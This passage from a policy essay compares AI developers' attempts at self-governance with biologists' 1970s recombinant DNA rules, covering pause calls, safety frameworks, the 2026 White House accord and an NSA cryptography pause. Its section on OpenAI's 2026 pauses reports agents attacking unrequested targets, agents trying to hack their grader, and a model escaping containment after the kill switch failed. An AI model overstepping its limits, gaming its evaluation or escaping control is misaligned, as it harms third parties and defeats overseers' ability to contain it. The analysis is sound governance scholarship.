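| 2020 | NeurIPS conference | Describe each paper's likely effects on society | Refusal to publish | A checklist replaced the statements in 2021 |
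| March 2023 | Signatories of an open letter | Pause the largest training runs for six months | None | No leading laboratory agreed |
| From September 2023 | Individual companies | Safety frameworks | Managers' authority over staff | In use, but often revised |
| October 2025 | Signatories of a statement | Prohibit superintelligence | None | No government has done so |
| August and September 2026 | OpenAI | Pause some of its own training | Managers' authority over staff | Pauses of two weeks and eleven days |
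| September 2026 | Heads of four companies | Slow down | None | A voluntary accord with no speed limit |

### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, invited AI researchers, executives and scholars to the conference center where biologists had met in 1975. The participants produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Signatories included Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind. Under the principles, developers should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards", and AI systems designed to improve themselves repeatedly must be under strict safety and control measures.

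The biologists of 1974 named two types of experiment, so a researcher could tell whether the halt covered a particular plan. "Corner-cutting" is not specific enough for a researcher to check a plan against it. The principles did not halt any work or set up a body to review it. NIH had made the biologists' rules a condition of funding, but no major funder did the same with the principles. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, but the resolution created no duties.

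Blue and Hogan argue that the organizers copied the parts of the 1975 model that critics had objected to, such as an invitation-only meeting where the people developing a technology set the terms of public debate. They find many of the principles vague. The one on personal data, for example, covers data that people generate but not data that companies collect about them. They also note that the AI researchers reversed the biologists' order. The biologists halted their experiments so they would have time to meet and write rules, while the institute met first and called for a pause six years later.

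This criticism is persuasive about enforcement, though the principles did influence what later groups wrote. Green (2021) reports in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that a 2019 analysis found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines with much the same themes. Green argues that this agreement on abstract ideals hid conflicts over how to apply them.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. It released only a small version because its researchers feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

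OpenAI could enforce this rule because it alone had the model, much as Stanley Cohen could set conditions for sharing his plasmid. But anyone with enough computing power could train a similar model and release it whenever they liked. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University published a replica of the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The next month the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger language model in full. OpenAI still kept to its own release schedule.

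Withholding models later became common, though safety was no longer the only reason. From 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-2's successor over the internet instead of letting people download it, which made misuse easier to monitor and also brought in revenue.

### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 the AI conference NeurIPS began requiring impact statements. Acceptance there matters to a researcher's career, and the organizers warned that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science was. But authors who saw no foreseeable consequences could write that the requirement did not apply to them.

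In 2021 the organizers replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which includes a question about possible harm to society. Authors may answer "no" to a question if they explain why. The organizers later began rejecting papers submitted without the checklist. They do enforce the rule, but it only requires researchers to think about harm and disclose it.

The conference's influence also depends on people wanting to publish there, and its organizers, like journal editors, have little power over a company that doesn't need to. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a technical report on its own website and withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety.

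### The six-month pause that nobody took

On 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the leading academic researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

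No leading laboratory agreed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5 and would not for some time. For part of the period, then, OpenAI may have done roughly what the signatories asked, but for its own reasons. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a model intended to compete with GPT-4. Musk was setting up a rival company, xAI, at about the time he signed.

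Unlike the signatories of 1974, the best-known academics who signed in 2023 did not run the laboratories they wanted to stop and had no grants or materials to withhold from them.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, later defended the decision to continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or seriously deceive people, so researchers could not have learned from them how to control more capable systems. In terms of the Collingridge dilemma, he thinks it was too early to know what a sensible rule would be.

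The biologists of 1974 paused their work without waiting for that knowledge. AI companies could at least have used a pause in 2023 to work out how to verify one another's promises, which they still could not verify in 2026. Amodei is also not a neutral judge of a pause, because his own company would have had to stop work.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. They wanted it to last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely and control them, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, and people from outside the field such as the political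 strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The chief executives of the leading AI companies did not sign the statement.

The conditions closely resemble those that the germline editing summit set in 2015. Like the summit, the signatories did not name anyone to decide whether the conditions were met. But the earlier organizers were telling colleagues how to behave, while the 2025 statement called for a prohibition, which needs governments to impose it. That made the statement closer to a petition than to a rule researchers made for themselves.

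### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published rules for itself, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024. All three use the same basic method. The company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must add specified safeguards before continuing.

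These rules are far more specific than the Asilomar AI Principles, and the companies can enforce them, since managers can stop a training run or dismiss someone who ignores an instruction. But the same managers can change the rules. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that it would achieve little by stopping while rivals continued. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such adjustment publicly.

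NIH relaxed the recombinant DNA rules mainly because the feared hazards looked smaller, but these two companies loosened their promises because of what their competitors were doing or might do. Their decisions are some of the clearest evidence in these cases that commercial rivalry can weaken a safety rule.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026. It described the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which gives two reasons. The first was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes how a large group of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. The second was early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest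 threshold for cyberattack skills in OpenAI's framework.

For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, and it extended that monitoring. The company estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

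This was a real but narrow sacrifice, because smaller training runs continued and OpenAI chose both the work it would stop and the conditions for resuming. The company had also slowed Astra's release, Axios reported on 7 August (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 11 September Astra was on sale and using so much computing power that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

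The second pause followed another failure, in which a research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. The kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. On 28 September, during the pause, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any training run for such models before continuing it.

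Some lasting changes followed. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

OpenAI's rivals did not have to do any of this. On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause came after two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos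 5 had taken unauthorized actions. OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore both halted similar work that summer without a common rule, and the public heard about Anthropic's pause only afterwards.

### The slowdown calls of September 2026

Employees had asked for a way to slow the whole industry before their bosses did. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 people at leading AI companies warned that automated AI research could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for a slowdown, but did not promise to stop work themselves, because each company was under pressure not to slow down alone.

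In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Then on 12 September Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. Over the next nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk wrote that "Dario is right" and Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

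Amodei was the only one of the four to set out a plan. Under it, Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have, to check whether the company kept its promises. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and he wanted democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

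The plan had limits. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He also thought American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. He said some forms of coordination were legally difficult without government support, probably referring to antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. The biologists of 1974 did not have this problem because they were mostly academics with nothing to sell.

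David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was just an election tactic or a bid for rules that would favor them. His challenge was useful but a little unfair, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, calls this a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does.

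On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed that a company developing advanced models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls on what the models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems;
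- a separate internal team to check that those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the rest.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. This is the nearest thing AI has to a common rule among its main developers, but it creates no legal duties and does not limit the speed of development. Trump called it "morally binding" and wanted the companies to police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more independent and capable.

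Anthropic kept its unilateral promise. Its chief executive reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, that outside evaluators have begun work there. He also proposes a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although Axios reported that an Anthropic blog post in June had called for a global one. Two months after the four leaders spoke, the only known slowdowns were those that individual companies had imposed on themselves after accidents.

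### A profession's norm and a firm's policy

A professional norm applies to everyone who does a certain kind of work, whoever employs them. A firm's policy applies to its own staff.

| | Profession's norm | Firm's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | Members of the field, usually after open debate | Executives and directors, whenever they choose |
| Who can see a breach | Colleagues, editors and others who follow the work | Staff, and any outsiders the firm admits |
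| Does it bind rivals? | Yes, if they value their standing in the field | No |

A firm can easily change its own policy. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on software to analyze military drone footage, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It removed the pledge in February 2025. By contrast, the scientists who loosened the recombinant DNA rules had to argue for each change in front of a committee that included critics.

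Breaches are also harder to see from outside a company. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public learned of those warnings from journalists. The evaluators now working at Anthropic could make such problems easier to discover if they are free to publish what they find. Openness doesn't guarantee discovery, though, because people who know of a breach may keep silent, as He Jiankui's confidants did.

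Computing has never had strong professional norms. Green points out that its main professional bodies, the IEEE and the ACM, cannot meaningfully punish members who violate their codes of ethics. Computing also lacks anything like a doctor's duty to a patient, which might unite people at different employers around the same standards.

### The case that firms are now the community that matters

A rule for the most advanced AI needs the agreement of the people who can build it, and most of them work for a few companies. Academics can write principles, but very few can afford to train a leading model.

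The companies can also enforce rules in ways that scientists usually cannot. They own the computers and the models, and they pay the researchers. When OpenAI decided to stop training in September 2026, the training stopped, which no open letter had achieved. The companies are also likely to see new hazards first, because accidents happen in their laboratories before anyone else has the model.

Amodei adds that competition can spread good practices. He writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety policy, those companies become much more interested in adopting it. Three companies published similar safety frameworks within nine months, which is consistent with this claim. But he concedes that competition can also produce a race to the bottom, and the later revisions to those frameworks are consistent with that too.

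### The case that this is not self-governance by scientists

In a company, the executives and directors who approve researchers' rules answer to investors, and the sums involved are large. Basu reports that Anthropic was planning a stock market listing that could value it at more than $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Investors' interests do not always win, however. Altman postponed OpenAI's listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do.

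Green doubts that individual engineers can do much to change corporate strategy. Executives can hide a project's full purpose from them, and those who protest often resign or lose their jobs while the company carries on. He thinks the most notable improvements have come from collective action by workers, activists, journalists and scholars.

AI researchers have considerable power when they act together, because their employers cannot easily replace them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, which forced the company to reinstate him within days. They used their power to restore a chief executive, not to enforce a safety rule. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement did not threaten to withhold their work.

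OpenAI acknowledges that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks, and argues for democratically accountable standards.

The objection is mostly right about the company frameworks, since scientists help write them but cannot keep them in force if executives change their minds. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore companies, because the biologists of the 1970s also relied on an institution they did not control, NIH, to enforce their rules. But NIH, unlike any AI company, could apply the same conditions to competing laboratories across the country and did not expect to profit from their experiments.

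## Is it too late for AI researchers to set the rules?

AI researchers alone can no longer set binding rules for the most capable models, and they probably never could. A few companies own those models, rivals abroad can match much of their work within months, and since June 2026 the US government has sometimes decided whether a company may release one. Researchers still have a chance to agree on narrower rules, such as how to handle dangerous results, but the government has begun to intervene in those areas too.

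### Commercialization

Companies took over the leading work in AI during the 2010s. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, which counted a wider range of notable models, attributed nearly 90% of those from 2024 to industry. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. By contrast, hardly any of the scientists at the 1973 Gordon Conference worked in private industry.

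AI also involves far more money than early genetic engineering did. Genentech began its insulin research with $100,000. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). A company with losses that large depends on investors, who expect it to sell the models it has trained.

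Commercial interests may also have weakened a government rule. President Trump planned to sign a broad executive order on AI on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Mondaq reports that the order he signed on 2 June gave officials up to 30 days to examine a model before release, down from 90 in an earlier plan. But Trump had also worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). It is hard to tell whether he mainly wanted to protect the companies or that lead.

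Berg's warning that scientists should agree on rules before corporate scientists dominate a field fits AI better than it fits any of the earlier cases. But AI is weak evidence that the warning is right, because AI researchers also lacked other advantages that the biologists had, including one main funder.

### Diffusion

Very few organizations can train a leading model from scratch because the hardware is so expensive. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied 500 large computing systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found that companies' share of the total computing power had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. The largest system, built by xAI, used 200,000 chips, and its hardware alone cost about $7 billion. These figures are more than a year old and cover only part of the world's capacity.

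Using or altering a finished model is much cheaper than training one. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Open-weight models are not far behind. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Opus is not Anthropic's strongest model, so the gap to the best models is larger than this comparison suggests.

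Estimates of the time lag are rougher. In a Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), an anonymous source cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The source was describing the drawbacks of pausing research, which is a reason to choose a low figure. An older measure also suggests a small lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

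That article concludes that a country gains little by giving up safety rules to stay ahead, since its lead will vanish within months anyway. The short lead also makes voluntary restraint harder, because a rule that only American companies followed would keep a new ability from everyone else for only a few months. The lag might grow if the leaders slowed down, since their rivals learn from published methods and from models already on sale, but nobody has tested this.

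### State interest

The June order set up what officials called a voluntary framework. Agencies use classified tests to measure how good a model is at cyberattacks. The NSA director then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that nothing in that section of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

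Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration has not published the framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers.

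The government may have intervened more often than the public knows. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and it compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

Legal writers criticized the order for opposite reasons. Heath (2026) objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order created the right structure but should have made that structure mandatory. Both complaints still apply, because companies now face something close to a requirement that no published rule defines.

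Congress could replace this arrangement with a law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals, none of which had passed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

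The bills on recombinant DNA failed in 1977 and 1978 as evidence accumulated that the hazard was small. Legislators in 2026 have seen AI models break into outside systems, so delay may not help opponents of the current AI bills in the same way.

### The cryptography pause

The NSA's dealings with AI companies over cryptography are the clearest example of the state taking control of a line of AI research. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

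Reuters' sources said all three companies did. Anthropic had held back since October, and Google had almost stopped by November. VandeHei is less certain that everyone complied.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect the government's new standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They had consulted officials about what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

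The companies did not mention a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If Reuters is right, they were arguing against a slowdown they had already accepted. But OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast the next day that the government had "correctly" decided that it should make such decisions. He seems to accept the NSA's authority, whether or not he agrees with the pause.

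The agency is now considering stricter rules, Geo News reports. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography, and the NSA would see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

Around 1980 the NSA asked academic cryptographers for something similar but could not penalize those who refused. The agency has more influence over AI companies today because it also helps decide which of their models need government review. That may explain why three rivals apparently stopped work even though no law or published order required it.

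Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research instead. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Intelligence officials, however, fear that China could steal the companies' results, a risk that stopping the research would reduce.

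The outcome depends partly on how quickly people can replace the weak systems. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. If Chinese developers really are only 90 days behind, some could find the same weaknesses before then.

### A closing date for AI

Several events in AI might seem to mark the closing of a window.

| Date | Event | Why it is a doubtful ending |
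|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Two graduates publish a copy of GPT-2 | Only OpenAI had agreed to wait |
| August 2023 | China's rules for public generative AI services take effect | They apply to services offered in China |
| August 2025 | EU duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | They replaced no rule that researchers were enforcing |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to stop training if safeguards fall behind | It was one company's policy |
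| June 2026 | The Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw two models | Researchers had no common rule on releases |

None of these ended a rule that nearly all leading developers were keeping. So by the test used for the other technologies, researchers never had a window to set rules for training and releasing advanced models. June 2026 still matters because the US government showed then that it could overrule a leading developer's decision to release a model.

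### Closed by money and competition

Many people would say that AI researchers once had a chance to set the rules and have lost it. In 2015, Grace recorded the astronomer Martin Rees's suspicion that a voluntary consensus like Asilomar's would be harder to reach because competition and commercial pressure had grown. Both have grown further since. In September 2026, the heads of four rival companies publicly agreed that development should slow down but set no common limit. If people with full authority over the leading laboratories cannot agree on binding limits, their employees are unlikely to.

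Employees could still threaten to leave over a safety rule, as OpenAI's staff did over their chief executive in 2023. But they would need to act together across several companies, and investors could offer large rewards to those who stayed.

### Open for narrower rules

A more hopeful view is that researchers can still agree on rules that would do little harm to their employers' business. They could decide which dangerous results to withhold, how to test models for particular abilities, and which accidents to report to one another. Such rules are specific enough to check, and most of the people they would bind work for a few companies. Physicists made a similar agreement in 1940 to withhold papers on fission.

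Companies also have reasons to want these rules, which don't require anyone to give up a product. An agreed test lets a careful developer prove that it is careful, and a report of an accident at one laboratory can keep another from repeating it.

However, governments are moving into the same areas. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The NSA runs the classified tests and wants the first look at code-breaking results. Self-governance would survive government involvement if officials enforced rules that researchers had written, as NIH did in 1976. In cryptography, officials so far seem to be writing the rules themselves.

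### Never open

The remaining position is that AI researchers never had a chance to set the rules. Biologists in 1974 depended heavily on one agency for funding and were worried about one kind of accident. AI researchers were funded by companies, universities and governments in many countries. Some worried about biased decisions, others about unemployment, misuse or loss of control, and many did not worry much. A moratorium has to specify which work must stop, and AI researchers never agreed on that.

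In 2019, outsiders copied GPT-2 within months, and no funder or supplier had a rule that would have stopped them. This weakens the best reply, which is that so few laboratories were building large language models then that they could have agreed on how to release them.

This position best fits the history of how AI models have been trained and released. People who say it is too late describe present conditions accurately, but they assume that researchers once had control, and there is little evidence of that. The case for narrower rules is compatible with both positions, because researchers can agree on what to report even if they can't agree on what to build.

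### Katja Grace's study of Asilomar

In July 2015 Grace examined the Asilomar conference for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that worked on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI wanted to know whether scientists had foreseen a danger and acted to reduce it, and what people worried about AI might learn from it. Grace interviewed Berg, Baltimore, the geneticist George Church and Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

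Grace compared the two cases on six features that seemed to make work on AI risk unlikely to succeed. The last column of the table updates the comparison.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI in 2015, according to Grace | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar danger | Partly | More so | Still largely true |
| Little concern among leading scientists | No | AI researchers rarely led | No |
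| Complicated prediction | Yes | Yes | Less so for cyberattacks |
| Remedy useless if the danger is not real | Mostly | Mixed | Mixed |
| Few chances to learn from mistakes | Yes | Yes | More, from smaller accidents |
| Action at least fifteen years ahead | No | Mostly | No |

The study concluded that the biologists had dealt with immediate dangers, which turned out to be almost nonexistent. Experts disagreed about whether the biologists should have known this at the time. The conference improved general laboratory safety and plausibly prevented regulation. MIRI cautioned that nobody had independently checked these conclusions.

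Grace was less sure that the scientists would have coped with a real danger. The weakened bacteria they relied on turned out hardier than they had believed. If the experiments had looked moderately dangerous, the scientists' wish to continue and avoid outside control might have outweighed their caution.

The two clearest differences Grace found between AI and recombinant DNA have since disappeared. Leading AI researchers now warn about their own technology, and models have already caused the kind of harm that people in 2015 expected much later. But Grace also listed conditions that had helped the biologists, including a small field, little early commercial activity and a cooperative funder, and AI has moved further from all of these. Only the threat of legislation and lawsuits, which frightened the biologists into agreement, has grown stronger.

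Even so, one of Grace's findings is useful for AI. Companies followed the recombinant DNA guidelines more rigorously than most universities did. Grace attributes this to social pressure in one passage and commercial incentives in another. The Food and Drug Administration's approval policy supports the commercial explanation.

### Where the comparison with biology fails

The leading AI developers are easier to gather than the biologists were, because there are so few of them. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. But each can raise billions of dollars and needs no grants, so meeting would not give the others power over a company that refuses to accept shared rules.

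Biologists could also start with strict rules and relax them as they learned that their experiments were safer than they had feared. But AI researchers can infer little about the safety of a more capable model from evidence that its predecessor is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing models they had not yet released. Collingridge's problem therefore recurs with each generation of models, because people learn what a sensible rule would be shortly before they need it. Researchers would have to keep enforcing and tightening their rules while the commercial value of breaking them grew.

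AI systems now do research themselves, which weakens the influence of professional standing. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) considers systems that form hypotheses, plan experiments and carry them out with little supervision. Human scientists coordinate through social trust, meetings and informal conversation, which the paper says may be too slow or unsuitable for such systems. It suggests that AI agents might instead need reputations that others can verify cryptographically, and contracts enforced by software.

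A scientist who fears losing the respect of colleagues may obey a rule even if breaking it carries no other penalty. An AI agent has no career to lose, so its owner has to restrict what it can do. This could make some rules easier to enforce on agents than on scientists, since a company can switch an agent off. Agents could also let a few people with enough computing power do work that once needed a research community, where someone might have objected.

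Tomašev and colleagues expect physical experiments to remain slow and expensive while ideas come to cost almost nothing to produce. If so, whoever controls access to laboratories, materials and patients will still be able to enforce rules in biology and medicine. Mathematics and cryptography need no laboratory, so enforcing rules in those fields depends almost entirely on controlling computers and models. This probably helps explain why the NSA's request concerned cryptography.

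### What would make researchers' rules binding

The earlier cases suggest that researchers' rules bind people only while someone is able and willing to withhold something everyone needs. Nobody outside the AI companies has used that power on researchers' behalf, so a law would probably have to create it. The cases do not imply that rules for AI become useless after a certain date.

Congress could let a regulator block the sale of any model whose developer ignored standards written by researchers, much as drug companies had to follow the NIH guidelines to win approval for their products. Another option is to restrict such developers' access to chips, because training a leading model takes so many of them. Either method would reach companies that need no grants, though a restriction on American sales would matter little to a foreign developer with customers elsewhere.

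The law would also have to let rivals agree on limits without breaking antitrust rules, and give outsiders enough access to detect breaches of those limits. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would help detect them.

Researchers would also need a public place to write and revise the standards. RAC gave biologists one, and its members argued over drafts that critics could read. Nobody outside the government and the companies can debate or revise an unpublished framework and classified tests. If officials keep writing the standards in private, AI may become safer, but its researchers will be following rules that others set.

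Open-weight models would be the hardest to cover, since a rule has to take effect before anyone publishes the weights. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate them. It is also unclear whether the US Constitution protects model weights as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing law in case it does.

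Control over chips is probably the most urgent of these possibilities. Like Stanley Cohen's control over his plasmid, it would stop working once there was another source. It would also fail if training a dangerous model became cheap.
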